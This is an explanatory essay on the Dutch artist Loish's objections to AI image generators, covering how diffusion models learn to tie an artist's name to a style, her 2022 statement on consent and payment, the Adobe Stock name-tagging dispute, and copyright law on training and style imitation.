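# Loish's objections to AI image generators and to the imitation of her style

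## Who Loish is and how an artist's name works in an image prompt

Loish is the working name of Lois van Baarle, a Dutch digital artist and character designer, born in 1985 and based in Utrecht. She is best known for stylised paintings of women and for helping design Aloy, the heroine of the 2017 video game *Horizon Zero Dawn*. Since 2022 she has publicly criticised image generators, programs such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney that produce a picture from a written description. People who use these programs can type an artist's name to get pictures that resemble that artist's work, and some have put her name on AI-generated images in her style and sold them. Her objections concern consent, payment and credit.

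### A career that depends on recognition

In the *FAQ* on her website, Loish calls herself self-taught. She began drawing digitally as a teenager and has posted her work online since 2003, at first on oekaki boards (websites where people draw in the browser and comment on each other's pictures) and on the art-sharing site DeviantArt. She then studied animation for five years, one in Ghent and four in Utrecht, but she says she built the foundation of her digital style on her own, from manga, French comics, Disney films and the Art Nouveau posters of Alphonse Mucha.

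Van Baarle has freelanced since August 2009. Her early jobs were scattered and often badly paid, and it took about five years for good work to come in steadily. Her online biography lists LEGO, Guerrilla Games, Amazon, EA and Coca-Cola among her character design clients. Guerrilla brought her onto *Horizon Zero Dawn* in 2013, according to *Loish finds the sweet spot between career and self-expression* (2020), a profile published by Patreon, the membership platform she uses. In it, she complains that non-disclosure agreements kept much of her client work private and that she no longer had time for her own drawings.

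So her income now comes from Patreon, artbooks, prints and limited-release products. Patreon members pay $5 or $10 and get a new tutorial video each month, and those on the higher tier also get a backlog of more than 50. The artbooks began on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where Loish reports that *The Art of Loish* (2016) raised £246,490 from 7,663 backers and *The Sketchbook of Loish* (2018) raised £383,404 from 9,665. That is roughly £32 and £40 per backer, before the cost of making and posting the books.

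These buyers all want something by her in particular. All three of her artbooks have her name in the title, and the third, *The Style of Loish*, is about how she arrived at her style. In Creative Bloq's *Superstar artist Loish reveals why making 'bad art' matters*, an interview republished when she had 2.2 million Instagram followers, she advises other artists to "Create a brand, a style, an identity" that can survive a change of platform. Client work also depends on viewers connecting a picture they like with an artist's name and later paying that artist. In ArtStation Magazine's *Exclusive Interview* (2018), she says companies browse the portfolio site ArtStation to collect images for mood boards and to find artists to approach.

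Lookalike pictures interfere with that chain, especially if they carry her name and turn up when someone searches for it. They threaten some sources of her income more than others. A generated image might plausibly replace a print or a character design, but a 40-minute video of her explaining how she inks a drawing is much harder to replace, since the customer is paying to learn from her. Members still have to discover her before they can subscribe, though, and they mostly do that through her pictures.

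Loish's pictures are also consistent. Design You Trust's *Dutch Digital Artist Creates The Most Warm, Ethereal Artworks* (2026) calls her portraits instantly recognizable and describes expressive female figures, soft glowing light, rich colour and flowing hair. These regularities help buyers recognise her work, and a statistical model can also learn to associate them with a word.

### From caption to picture

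Stable Diffusion is the easiest generator to explain, because its developers published the design and outsiders can inspect its training data, the images and captions from which it learned to link words to visual features. Midjourney is closed, so outsiders can study the images it produces but not how it produces them.

The link between a name and a look starts with captions. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes how a team built the dataset of that name, which, with its English-language part, supplied the training data for several versions of Stable Diffusion. The team searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for images with alt text, the short description a web page can include in case an image fails to load. They discarded very short texts and very small files, then scored each remaining pair with CLIP, a pair of neural networks that turn a picture and a text into lists of numbers, which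 are close together when the text fits the picture. They also discarded pairs with a poor fit. This removed about 90% of the data and left some 5.85 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

None of these steps establishes who made a picture. An artist's name gets into the dataset only if somebody typed it into a page's alt text, as a shop selling a "mermaid print by Loish" or a fan with a blog might do. The same painting reposted as "girl with red hair" may also get in, but the model can't learn to connect it with her name from that text.

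Next comes the training, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out. One network compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent. The training procedure adds random noise to the latent, and a second network has to estimate that noise, with the caption as a clue. Training adjusts the second network to make this quantity small, on average over many pictures and noise levels:

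‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε is the added noise, z_t is the noisy latent at noise level t, y is the caption, τ is the text encoder that turns the caption into numbers, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. If pictures with "Loish" in the caption tend to share glowing light and flowing hair, an estimate that leans towards those features whenever the name is present will be slightly more accurate. Training pushes the network towards such estimates, so it learns the style without anyone programming it in.

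The caption reaches the picture through a mechanism called cross-attention. The text encoder produces a table of numbers with one row for each word or fragment of a word. At several layers of the network, each region of the picture is compared with every row and receives a weighted mixture of them:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Q comes from the picture, K and V come from the text, and d is a scaling constant. An artist's name adds rows to K and V, just as "woman" or "sea" does. The name can affect the whole picture, while "hat" mostly affects one part of it.

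To make a new picture, the program removes noise without any original to recover. In Stable Diffusion, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes it, the program starts with a latent of pure random noise, uses the network to remove noise step by step, guided by an encoding of the prompt (the text the user types), and decodes the result into an image. It does not look up any of the artist's paintings, so any effect the name has comes from the values that training left in the network.

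### The guidance formula

Left at that, prompts would have a rather weak grip on the picture. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, and *Generative Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted it. During training, the developers blank out the caption at random some of the time, so that a single network learns to estimate noise both with and without a text. When generating, the program computes both estimates at every step and combines them:

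ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

In words, the guided estimate is (1 + w) times the estimate made with the prompt c, minus w times the estimate made without it. With s = 1 + w, the same formula takes the more intuitive form found in *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025):

ε̃ = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

That is, the program starts from the estimate it makes without a prompt and adds s times the difference that the prompt makes. At s = 0, the prompt has no effect. At s = 1, the result is the ordinary prompted estimate. Above 1, the program exaggerates the prompt's effect. Ho and Salimans found that this improves the quality of individual images but reduces variety.

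An artist's name in a prompt is a style prompt, a part of the text used to request a particular look. The formula amplifies it along with everything else in the prompt. In the following hypothetical example, which uses invented numbers, a user types "portrait of a woman by the sea" and then, with the same random starting noise, "portrait of a woman by the sea, loish".

Consider a single number in the latent at the first step. The estimate without a prompt is 0.20 in both runs, since the noise is the same and no text is involved. The estimate is 0.30 with the plain prompt and 0.34 with "loish" added. Let s be 7.

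- Without the name: 0.20 + 7 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.90
- With the name: 0.20 + 7 × (0.34 − 0.20) = 1.18

The name moved the raw estimate by 0.04 and the guided one by 0.28, seven times as much. The ratio would be s with other numbers too, because subtracting one guided estimate from the other cancels the unprompted terms and leaves s times the difference that the name makes. The cancellation is exact only at the first step, because afterwards the two runs have different latents, which drift further apart. If training had never tied "loish" to anything visual, the second estimate would have stayed near 0.30, and multiplying the small difference by seven would have had little effect.

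In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison for 110 artists whose names Stable Diffusion users often type. They generated images from the same prompt and starting noise with and without an artist's name, then used CLIP to score how similar the two results were. A lower score means the name changed the image more. For SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, the average score was 0.571 with short prompts and 0.738 with long ones adapted from real users, so a name had more effect when the prompt contained little else. Adding a second artist to a short prompt changed the image less than adding the first.

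Two more recent models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, often barely responded to artists' names. Su and colleagues suspect that the developers had filtered the training data, and they note that a user might still get an artist's style by describing it. All these scores are averages, so they don't show how strongly any model responds to "loish".

### Training, prompting and fine-tuning

"AI copying an artist" can refer to three different acts. A company may train a model on her work, a user may type her name into a prompt, or someone may fine-tune a model on her images. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of images, such as one artist's portfolio. Different people usually do these things, and any of them can happen without the others.

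A model can be trained on an artist's work without being able to imitate it on request. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many images imitation requires. They took 400 classical and 400 modern art styles, generated 1,000 pictures for each, scored them against the matching training images, and looked for the number of training images at which the scores jump. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, that number was 112 for the classical set and 198 for the modern one. For version 2.1, it was 185 and 241. These estimates describe a whole group of styles and may not hold for any one artist. They also assume that the model learns equally from every image, which the researchers doubt. As a check, one art expert rated pictures in 20 styles, and the ratings agreed with the estimated threshold 95% of the time, which is encouraging but rests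 on one person's judgment.

One of their outliers, the painter Gustav Adolf Mossa, had only 19 images under his full name, yet the model imitated him well. There were 15,850 under "Mossa" alone. Loish's work also goes by more than one name, since a caption may credit "Loish", "Lois van Baarle" or her Instagram handle, loisvb. These overlap much less than Mossa's two names do, so what a model learns under one may not carry over to another. Counting captions for only one of them could easily overstate or understate how well a model can imitate her.

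Anyone can type the name of an artist whose pictures were never in the training data. The text encoder will still turn the name into numbers, but the rest of the network won't associate them with anything in particular. The Flux result comes close to this, since users type the name and the style often fails to appear. A name in a prompt is therefore good evidence of what the user wanted, but weaker evidence of what the model learned.

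Fine-tuning can make a model imitate an artist even if the prompt doesn't name them and the model's original training data didn't include their work. *Glaze* (2023), which presents a tool for protecting artists from imitation, describes the typical case, in which someone downloads an artist's pictures and uses them to fine-tune a general model that a company has released openly. This doesn't take many pictures. For *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023), researchers fine-tuned more than 11,000 models, each on a single style or artist, using an average of about 7 images per model in one collection and 12 in another. Their prompts referred to each style with the placeholder "V*" instead of an artist's name.

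This limits what each remedy can do. If a company leaves an artist's work out of its next training run, someone can still fine-tune an older model on a dozen of her pictures. If it blocks her name in prompts, her work stays in the training data and users can still describe the look. Loish's December 2022 statement is about training data, as is most of the argument over consent.

The two basic proposals for handling consent are opt-in, where developers may use a work only if the artist agrees, and opt-out, where they may use it unless the artist objects. They differ only for artists who have said nothing, including those who don't know their work is in a dataset. Opt-out also requires artists to find their work, which is hard because much of what a web crawl collects is copies posted by other people, under captions the artist didn't write and may never find. An objection made after training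 does not by itself change a model already trained on the work.

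## Consent and payment: her December 2022 statement on training data

In December 2022 artists publicly protested against the portfolio site ArtStation in a dispute over whose permission AI developers need. AI-generated images had begun to appear on the site's homepage early that month. On Tuesday 13 December, members started uploading an image of a red "no" sign over the letters "AI", and by the next day it had flooded the trending page, according to PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022). Some protesters disliked seeing generated pictures next to work that had taken hundreds of hours. Others objected that developers had trained the generators on their pictures without asking.

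ArtStation responded that its guidelines did not prohibit AI and promised tags that would let artists allow or refuse training, the games-industry site 80 Level reported. By 16 December it had a "NoAI" tag, and its new terms prohibited scraping tagged work for AI. But the tag was off by default, and artists had to add it to each picture individually. That same week Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, announced with the artists' group Spawning that artists could opt out of training for the upcoming version 3. The protest continued, with many protesters wanting an opt-in system rather than the opt-out systems both companies offered.

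Loish backed the protest in a statement on her social media. Manton Reece quoted part of it in his blog post *Loish on AI art* (2022) on 15 December, so she wrote it before the NoAI tag existed. Xquissive's *Artists are making a statement against AI art* (2022) quotes it at greater length. That article is dated 17 December and says that she posted the statement on Facebook "yesterday". That would be a day after Reece's post, but she may have posted the statement on more than one platform, or Xquissive may have written most of the article earlier and only updated it on the 17th. She also gave an interview that year with Danar Worya, *The creative's view on art and AI*, but her website lists only its title and year, not what she said.

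### Four premises

In the statement, Loish says that developers used datasets containing her art to train image generators, that she did not consent, that she gets "zero compensation", and that the generators are paid commercial products. She concludes that this is "commercial use of my art without my consent" and that artists deserve payment for it.

The first claim is very likely true of Stable Diffusion, because its training data came from a crawl of the public web and she had been posting pictures online for 19 years by then. In the passages that Xquissive quotes, she doesn't say how she checked, but another artist in the same article, Kelly McKernan, reports finding nearly everything McKernan had shared since 2010 through haveibeentrained.com, a site for searching the data. Midjourney's training data could not be searched that way, so the claim about Midjourney was an inference, though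 a reasonable one.

Everyone agrees that the developers didn't ask Loish for permission, but not on whether they had to. An artist who posts a picture on a public website expects people to look at it, link to it and learn from it, and expects search engines to index it. Loish thinks training goes beyond what she agreed to by posting, and she has to show why in the rest of her argument.

Her third claim is also true, but it leaves open what a fair payment would be. Suppose that 1,000 of her pictures are among the 5.85 billion in LAION-5B and that developers split $100 million equally among all the pictures. Both the 1,000 and the $100 million are invented. She would receive about $17, or 1.7 cents a picture. An equal split would undervalue any artist whose name users often type. A fee for each use of a name would suit such artists better, though it wouldn't cover users who describe an artist's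 style instead. On numbers like these, consent is worth more to her than a share of a pool, because she could refuse until developers offered a price she accepted.

The fourth claim is only partly right. Midjourney sells subscriptions, but Stability released Stable Diffusion free for anyone to download and use, including commercially. This is a weak defense of Stability, because a company can give a model away and still profit from the customers and investors it attracts, and an artist whose work competes with the generated pictures gains nothing from the model being free.

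Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who has worked on Marvel films, made nearly the same case to the US Senate in July 2023, saying that AI companies use artists' work "without consent, credit, or compensation" (Ortiz, 2023). In her statement as quoted, Loish asks for consent and compensation but doesn't mention credit.

### The comparison with music

Loish also pointed out that Stability had a music generator that used only royalty-free music. She quoted the company's explanation that diffusion models are prone to memorization, so releasing one trained on copyrighted data could cause legal problems. She asked, "Why is the work of visual artists being treated differently?"

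Her statement was correct in substance. The generator was Dance Diffusion, made by Harmonai, a part of Stability AI. Weights & Biases' *A Gentle Introduction to Dance Diffusion* lists six models and their training data, which included piano recordings, songs by Jonathan Mann and the calls of Canada geese. Music Ally (2022) reported that Stability described the data as public domain, Creative Commons-licensed or contributed by artists, and called its method "opt-in only".

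Zach Evans, who created Dance Diffusion, gave the same reason she quoted. In Weights & Biases' *Harmonai, Dance Diffusion and The Audio Generation Revolution*, an interview from September 2022, he says a model that reproduced copyrighted music would be bad legally and bad science, and that he didn't yet have the tests to rule this out. He also says he had been testing models on a lot of electronic music but had released nothing trained on it. So his caution was more about what Harmonai released than what it trained on in private.

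Stability may not have taken the same care with pictures partly for a technical reason. A model trained on a few thousand songs by one man is more likely to reproduce one of them than a model trained on billions of pictures is to reproduce a particular picture. But image models do sometimes reproduce their training data. Researchers who tried about 300,000 captions told Gizmodo that they found a memorization rate of 0.03%, which would be about 90 captions. They said memorization was rarer still in models whose developers had removed duplicate images from the training data, but they expected every diffusion model to do it to some degree.

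Fear of lawsuits probably explains more of the difference. The companies interviewed for Water & Music's *Why music AI companies are not flirting with copyright infringement* knew of models trained on unlicensed songs, such as OpenAI's Jukebox, which used 1.2 million. Several said they would not build on these models because it was too risky. Unlike record companies, most freelance illustrators can't afford to sue. If fear of lawsuits was the reason, it supports Loish's complaint that visual artists got worse treatment, but it doesn't show that training on their pictures was illegal.

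Dance Diffusion made short clips and took no text prompts, so it doesn't show that a company could have built anything like Stable Diffusion from permitted work alone. Musicians in general also didn't keep the advantage she described. In June 2024 the major record companies sued the music generators Suno and Udio, alleging that they had trained on copyrighted recordings without permission.

Stability moved from opt-in to opt-out. It trained the first two models of Stable Audio, its later music service, on the catalogue of the stock library AudioSparx, whose artists could opt out. Ed Newton-Rex, the head of Stable Audio, quit in November 2023 to protest how the company handled training data for images, according to *Stability AI and ethics of genAI for music*.

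### What would change her mind

Loish wrote that she would be against AI art until developers had an "ethically sourced" database and paid the artists whose pictures were in it. She also wanted platforms to do everything they could to prevent scraping.

A stock library that pays its artists and lets them opt out would meet Loish's condition on payment. It would probably fall short on consent, since it treats an artist who never read the email as having agreed. Her demand about scraping is harder to meet because other people post copies of artists' work, and ArtStation's tag doesn't cover those copies. The Art Newspaper (2024) expects the copies to outlast any opt-out and suggests that opting in may be safer because it makes an artist's work easier to track. This seems like odd advice for someone who doesn't want to take part. If opting out doesn't work, that is at least as good a reason for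 developers to ask first as it is for artists to opt in.

### Does a generator only take inspiration?

Loish disputed the common defence that image generators learn from pictures just as artists do. She wrote that her art was "literally being fed into these generators" and then "spat back out" by a program with "no inherent sense of what is respectful to artists".

This reply is hard to reconcile with how Loish developed her own style, which draws on manga, French comics, Disney films and Mucha posters. She singles out the comic artist Aurore BlackCat and Disney's *The Little Mermaid*, says she drew "a ton of Ariel fan art" early on, and has published a map of the artists who influenced her. Presumably she asked none of them for permission and paid them nothing beyond the price of a book or a cinema ticket. The fan art is especially awkward because Disney owns the character, so drawing Ariel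 is closer to ordinary copyright infringement than generating a portrait that merely has Loish's kind of lighting.

"Spat back out" doesn't describe what generators usually do, since the researchers rarely found copies. "Fed into" is accurate, because developers download the files and run them through the training program. But the downloading is very unlikely to be what bothers her, since she would surely object just as much if a company trained a model by pointing a camera at a screen that showed her work, without saving her files.

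The remark about respect seems more promising. An artist who borrows from another knows whose work it is, and can credit them or decide that a picture has come too close. Loish accepts style borrowing by people who give credit, which a generator can't do. But the cartoonist Nina Paley argues in *Soul and Intention* that the intention behind an AI picture comes from the person who wrote the prompt. If so, that person can also show respect, for example by not typing a living artist's name. This works for someone who types "loish", but someone who types "girl with flowing hair" gets a picture that owes a little to Loish and to thousands of others, and has no way of knowing whom to credit.

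That second picture, however, fits her own advice rather well. She tells young artists to draw on a variety of sources "rather than just one or two", and a prompt that names no artist draws on more sources than any person could. Adding her name narrows them to close to one. By that standard, prompting for her style is a worse offence than the training, although her statement is about the training.

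Scale is probably the biggest difference between human and AI learning, though the quoted passages don't mention it. Loish spends 10 to 20 hours on a detailed painting. A teenager who studies her work for years becomes one more artist who also has to spend hours on each picture. Once developers have trained a model, anyone can generate a picture in seconds. Paley agrees that AI is faster but considers this an advantage. She writes that all creative work is derivative and that "AI simply derives faster and better than humans."

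But speed alone doesn't show that anyone has wronged her. *AI Art is Theft* (2024) recalls that in 1859 the poet Charles Baudelaire called photography "art's most mortal enemy", and photographs later displaced most painting. Few people now think that photographers owed the painters anything. But a camera works without anyone's paintings, while developers needed artists' pictures to build image generators that compete with those artists. *AI Art is Theft* concludes that the wrong is a theft of labour. Glendon Mellow, a Canadian artist whose work was in Stable Diffusion's training data, similarly told OpenMind that developers had treated artists' work "like a strip mine".

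I think this is the best version of her argument. It explains why she asks for payment, and it doesn't depend on the model storing her pictures. It still doesn't easily account for Aurore BlackCat, who also put labour into a style that now sells artbooks.

The strongest defence of training on public images starts from the point that a model mostly keeps regularities, such as which shapes and colours tend to go with which words, and nobody owns those. If people could own styles, Loish might have needed a licence from Mucha's heirs. Search engines also copy pictures in bulk without permission, and most people are glad that they do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that one theory in the artists' lawsuit against Stable Diffusion is "extremely dangerous for human creators", and that others would interfere with research and search engines. Requiring permission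 might also favour companies that already own huge picture libraries, and those companies would not necessarily treat freelancers any better.

The comparison to search engines seems to me the weakest part of this defence, because a search engine sends people to the artist's page, while a generator can give them a reason not to go there.

### "A blatant breach of my copyright"

The *FAQ* on her website makes a stronger claim than the statement did. Answering a question about stolen art, Loish says she has found her work on clothing, phone cases and book covers, and that more recently it has gone into databases for generative AI "under the guise of 'fair use'". She acknowledges that some people see a legal grey area, but calls it "a blatant breach of my copyright". The answer is undated and refers readers to a separate post for her wider views. For ordinary theft, she recommends a takedown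 notice under the DMCA, a US copyright law. Such a notice can get a phone case removed from a shop, but one artist's influence on a trained model has no equivalent listing to remove.

Copyright gives her control over copying, and training involves copying. Whether it breaches her copyright depends on exceptions, which differ from country to country.

In the US the main exception is fair use, which courts judge by factors including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. The case closest to hers is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which McKernan, Ortiz and the cartoonist Sarah Andersen brought in January 2023 against Stability, Midjourney and DeviantArt. In August 2024 the judge let the main copyright claims go ahead without deciding whether training was fair use. The Center for Art Law (2025) counted more than forty pending AI lawsuits in July 2025 and called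 fair use the pivotal question in them. It also cited *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which a court found that a company had infringed copyright by training a legal research tool on a competitor's material, though that tool wasn't generative.

In June 2025, two California court rulings about books favoured AI developers on training. In the Meta case, however, the judge said that training without permission would often be illegal because the output could flood the market for the originals. That reasoning could help an illustrator who can show lost sales.

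In the UK, Getty Images sued Stability over its photographs but dropped the claim about training, for lack of evidence that it had happened in the country. Getty still argued that Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy. In November 2025 the High Court rejected this, because the model doesn't store the pictures. Getty won only a narrow point about trade marks, and later got permission to appeal on the copyright question. The ruling conflicts with Loish's description of her art as "literally integrated into the system", at least as a legal claim. A week later, though, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorized by OpenAI's models did count as copies.

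Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who led early work on extracting training images from models, is uneasy about such arguments. Carlini (2025) writes that lawyers cite his papers as evidence both for and against infringement, although he wrote them about privacy and security. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) likewise warns against treating a model's ability to reproduce an image as proof of copying in the legal sense.

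EU law matters most for an artist in Utrecht, at least where the copying happens in the EU. A 2019 directive lets anyone, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For online work, the reservation should be machine-readable, and ArtStation's NoAI tag is an attempt at one. Research organisations have a separate exception, which artists can't opt out of. A Hamburg court relied on that exception in 2024 when rejecting a photographer's claim against LAION, the German non-profit behind LAION-5B.

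The word "blatant" overstates her legal position. In the EU, her case would depend on who copied her work, where they copied it, and whether she had already reserved her rights when they did. LAION released its dataset months before ArtStation offered her a tag.

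## Style, credit and name: her rules for borrowing and the Adobe Stock complaint

Loish doesn't object to imitation itself. On the permission page of her website, she lets other artists use her art as a reference, try out her way of painting and do what she calls "style borrowing". She asks only that they link to the picture they used and credit her with a link to her website or social media. Tattoos don't need a credit, though she would like a photo of the result. Anyone who wants to use her artwork commercially has to contact her about a licence.

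Loish is relaxed about people borrowing her style, but she allows it on certain terms, and permission for some uses doesn't cover all of them. The page is undated and doesn't mention AI, so she may have written it before image generators existed. Her complaint about people borrowing her style with software is consistent with her terms if the reason behind them also counts against generated pictures.

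### Three pictures in her style

Loish would allow a student to paint a study of one of her portraits and post it on Instagram with a link to the original. People who like the study can click through to her work, and nobody will think that Loish painted the study.

Suppose someone types "portrait of a woman by the sea, loish" into Stable Diffusion, posts the result and writes "style by Loish" underneath, with a link to her website. Viewers can click through as before, but the user can't link to a reference picture because the program didn't look one up. Loish would presumably still object despite the credit, because developers trained the model on her art without her consent. Her objection would therefore rest on her argument about consent rather than her rule about credit. If she had opted in to the training, it is hard to see what else she could object to.

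The last picture comes from the same prompt, but the user sells it without mentioning her. This meets none of her terms, because the buyer isn't told about her and she gets no money or visitors.

The comparison with human artists is awkward here because, strictly speaking, she asks them for credit too. Many working illustrators have probably picked up something from her lighting or her way of drawing hair, and they sell their pictures without linking to her. It is unclear whether they would also need a licence, because she requires one for commercial use of "my artwork", which most naturally means her own pictures. Loish herself credits her influences in interviews and in a published map of them, not under each painting.

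Her rule therefore works more like a courtesy among artists than a contract. When borrowing takes years of practice and borrowers have reputations to protect, a courtesy can work even if some people ignore it. It offers much less protection against an anonymous seller who uploads a thousand pictures in a week.

### The Adobe Stock complaint

Adobe Stock is a marketplace where contributors upload pictures and customers pay to use them. It accepts AI-generated images, including ones made with other companies' generators. In June 2023 Kelly McKernan complained on Twitter that sellers there were using McKernan's name as a tag for AI-generated art.

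Two months later, a Twitter user called Wetterschneider searched the site for more artists' names and posted the results. Creative Bloq's *Artists complain of AI 'copyright infringement' on Adobe Stock* (2023) reports that the searches often returned hundreds of AI-generated images that the artists hadn't made. There were 334 for the digital artist Beeple, and Wetterschneider objected to an $80 price for art that used Beeple's name as a selling point. Loish's name also returned results, but the article doesn't give a number. Some of the images at least partly resembled the named artist's work.

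On 17 August Loish asked Adobe on Twitter why "my name can be found in your AI generated adobe stock images" without her permission. She told Creative Bloq that she opposed the use of her art in generative AI databases, and that "so-called ethical AI stock images" should not mimic the styles of artists who hadn't opted in. "It's copyright infringement, in my eyes," she added. She was directing the word "ethical" at Adobe, which had advertised that it trained its own image generator, Firefly, only on Adobe Stock and commercially licensed pictures.

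The searches are good evidence that sellers had linked artists' names to their images, probably through tags or other metadata, but weaker evidence of how the sellers made the images. A seller could add "loish" to the keywords of a picture unrelated to her work to reach customers who search for her. The searches would also miss pictures made by typing her name into a generator if the seller left it out of the title and keywords.

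Adobe replied that its rules already prohibited AI images made from prompts that refer to people, including artists, unless the contributor had the legal right to do so. It promised to remove such images and said it could suspend or close the accounts of people who broke the rules. On 19 August, two days after Loish's post, MatHayward (2023), in *Important generative AI reminders*, told contributors on Adobe's forum not to submit anything made with prompts "in the style of other artists". So Adobe and Loish agreed that sellers shouldn't use her name this way, but sellers did it anyway.

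The estate of the photographer Ansel Adams also complained, saying it had contacted Adobe repeatedly since August 2023 about AI-generated images. In a public exchange that Smithsonian Magazine quotes, it told the company to "stop putting the onus on individual artists/artists' estates" to police the site. PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Getting New Tools to Protect Real Artists From AI-Generated Harm* reports that Adobe's filter had not automatically flagged Adams's name, one of the most famous in photography. Adobe admitted it hadn't handled such cases well enough. It added many artists to its list of flagged names and planned a button to send reports to a human reviewer. In September Adobe (2024) again promised stronger moderation of artists' names and of titles that refer to an artist's style.

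Adobe's *Content Policy* now bars contributors from putting an artist's name in a title, keyword or AI prompt, and from using phrases such as "in the style of" and "inspired by". Photographs and illustrations can qualify for an editorial exception, but AI-generated images can't. Adobe's FAQ for contributors, updated in June 2026, permits prompts for an artist's style if the work is out of copyright and no other rights apply. A contributor could therefore probably ask a generator for the style of Alphonse Mucha, who died in 1939 and whose work Loish learned from, but not for Loish's own style.

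Adobe can check titles and keywords automatically, but it usually can't see what a contributor typed into another company's program. Someone can still generate a picture with "loish" in the prompt and upload it as "girl with flowing hair". Leaving out her name would resolve the complaint in her tweet about the use of her name, but not her complaint to Creative Bloq about the use of her style. It would also make the picture harder for her to find, since artists discovered the problem in 2023 by searching for their names.

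### When the name is the problem

The illustrator Hollie Mengert made the complaint about names more explicitly. In autumn 2022 Ogbogu Kalu, a Reddit user and engineering student who wanted to make comics, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 of her pictures. He released the model for anyone to use, with "holliemengert artstyle" as the trigger phrase. Baio (2022) interviewed both of them for *Invasive Diffusion*. Kalu hadn't known Mengert's work before he helped another user with the training, which took him about two and a half hours and cost less than $2.

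Mengert would have refused permission, and for some pictures she couldn't have given it because clients such as Disney owned them. But she said that "the biggest thing for me is just that my name is attached to it." She would have some distance from anything strange that people made with a generic illustration tool. She also thought the model imitated her badly. It picked up her colours and brush textures but not the expressive characters that she thinks get her hired. A poor imitation is less likely to replace her, but one with her name on it can give people a wrong idea of what she does.

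Kalu told Baio that he had used her name because all the pictures came from one artist, and he didn't want to look as if he was hiding her influence. When he heard that she was unhappy, he renamed the model "Illustration-Diffusion" and added a note that she wasn't affiliated with it. The model stayed online, and two days later he released another, trained on 40 pictures by the comic artist James Daly III.

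Mengert wanted her name off the tool, while Loish asks people who borrow her style to put her name on their work. These wishes are compatible, because a name can be used to credit an artist or to advertise her style. A student who writes "after Loish" under a study credits her for the look and makes clear that someone else made the picture. Putting "Loish" in the name of a model or the keywords of a stock image advertises that people can get her look there. Loish asks for credit, and she complained to Adobe about something close to advertising. But her tweet was a single question, and it didn't include the reasons Mengert gave.

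### When the name stops leading to the artist

Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator whose name was especially popular in early Stable Diffusion prompts, worried instead that AI images would make his own work hard to find. At first he thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched his name to see whether a piece he had worked on was out yet, and found pictures that carried his name but weren't his. In *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it* (2022), he says that it had been only a month, and that in a year "I probably won't be able to find my work out there". He doesn't blame the people who use his name in prompts, since for them it is "a cool experiment".

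Suppose the web contains 3,000 pictures by an artist under her name, and people post 1,000 AI-generated ones a month with her name in the caption. After a year, her work would have fallen from 100% to 20% of the pictures under her name. To get back to half, she would have to add 9,000 paintings. At 10 hours each, the low end of what Loish spends on a detailed painting, that would take about 45 years of full-time work.

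The example exaggerates the risk for Loish, because search engines rank pictures instead of choosing them at random. An artist with millions of followers will probably stay near the top of the results for her own name, but someone with 500 followers and an equally recognisable style could disappear from theirs much sooner. Loish writes that her own shop is the only place to buy her work. If that was already true in 2023, Adobe Stock, unlike a search engine, had none of her pictures to show, and customers who searched for her there would have found only pictures by other people.

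Loish doesn't mention this kind of burial in her tweet, her comment to Creative Bloq, her FAQ or the quoted parts of her 2022 statement. The argument is Rutkowski's, and she isn't known to have made it, though it would be a natural worry for someone who depends on people finding her through her pictures.

It also complicates her rule about credit. When a user writes "style by Loish" under a generated picture, search engines have one more picture to show for her name. A few hundred thousand of these could hide her own work, even if every user followed her instructions, whereas a few hundred credited studies by students won't hide it and may well lead people to it.

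### Is imitating a style copyright infringement?

In the Netherlands and the US, copyright generally protects particular works rather than style, so a court has to compare one picture with another. If a generated portrait reproduced the pose, composition and details of a specific painting by Loish, she could have a strong claim, but if it only had glowing light, flowing hair and the sort of face she likes to draw, the court would have no particular painting to compare it with.

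This limit makes sense because a style has no clear boundaries and hardly any artist invents one from nothing. Copyright in the EU lasts until 70 years after the artist's death, so if it covered style, the first person to claim a way of painting hair could keep everyone else from using it for a century or more.

Her comment makes more sense if she meant that the training was the infringement, since she was speaking of artists who hadn't opted in to "the use of their art". Whether training is infringement is unsettled, and it doesn't depend on what the generated pictures look like. As a claim about style alone, her comment is wrong under current law, though "in my eyes" suggests she was giving her own view and not a legal opinion.

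The leading Dutch case on imitating an artist's style, *Broeren/Duijsens* (2013), concerned paintings of cheerful fat people. Gerdine Duijsens painted them first, and a Mr Broeren then painted similar ones. An appeal court held that he had acted unlawfully by causing needless confusion, but the Dutch Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that copyright in features of style would restrict artists' freedom too much and slow cultural development. Duijsens couldn't get the same protection through the general law on wrongful acts either, because that would defeat the purpose of leaving styles free. The court added that slavish imitation of a style could be unlawful under additional circumstances, but needless imitation that confuses the public is not enough.

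Dirk Visser, a professor of intellectual property law at Leiden, thinks that AI creates those circumstances. In *Stijlnabootsing met AI is onrechtmatig* ("Imitating style with AI is unlawful"), Visser (2023) considers a user who tells a model trained on a living artist's work to imitate that artist. He argues that the user acts unlawfully if the result looks as though the artist made it, whether or not anyone has infringed copyright. His main reasons are that this takes no creativity, effort or investment, whereas Broeren painted his fat ladies himself, and that the result can replace a purchase or commission from the artist.

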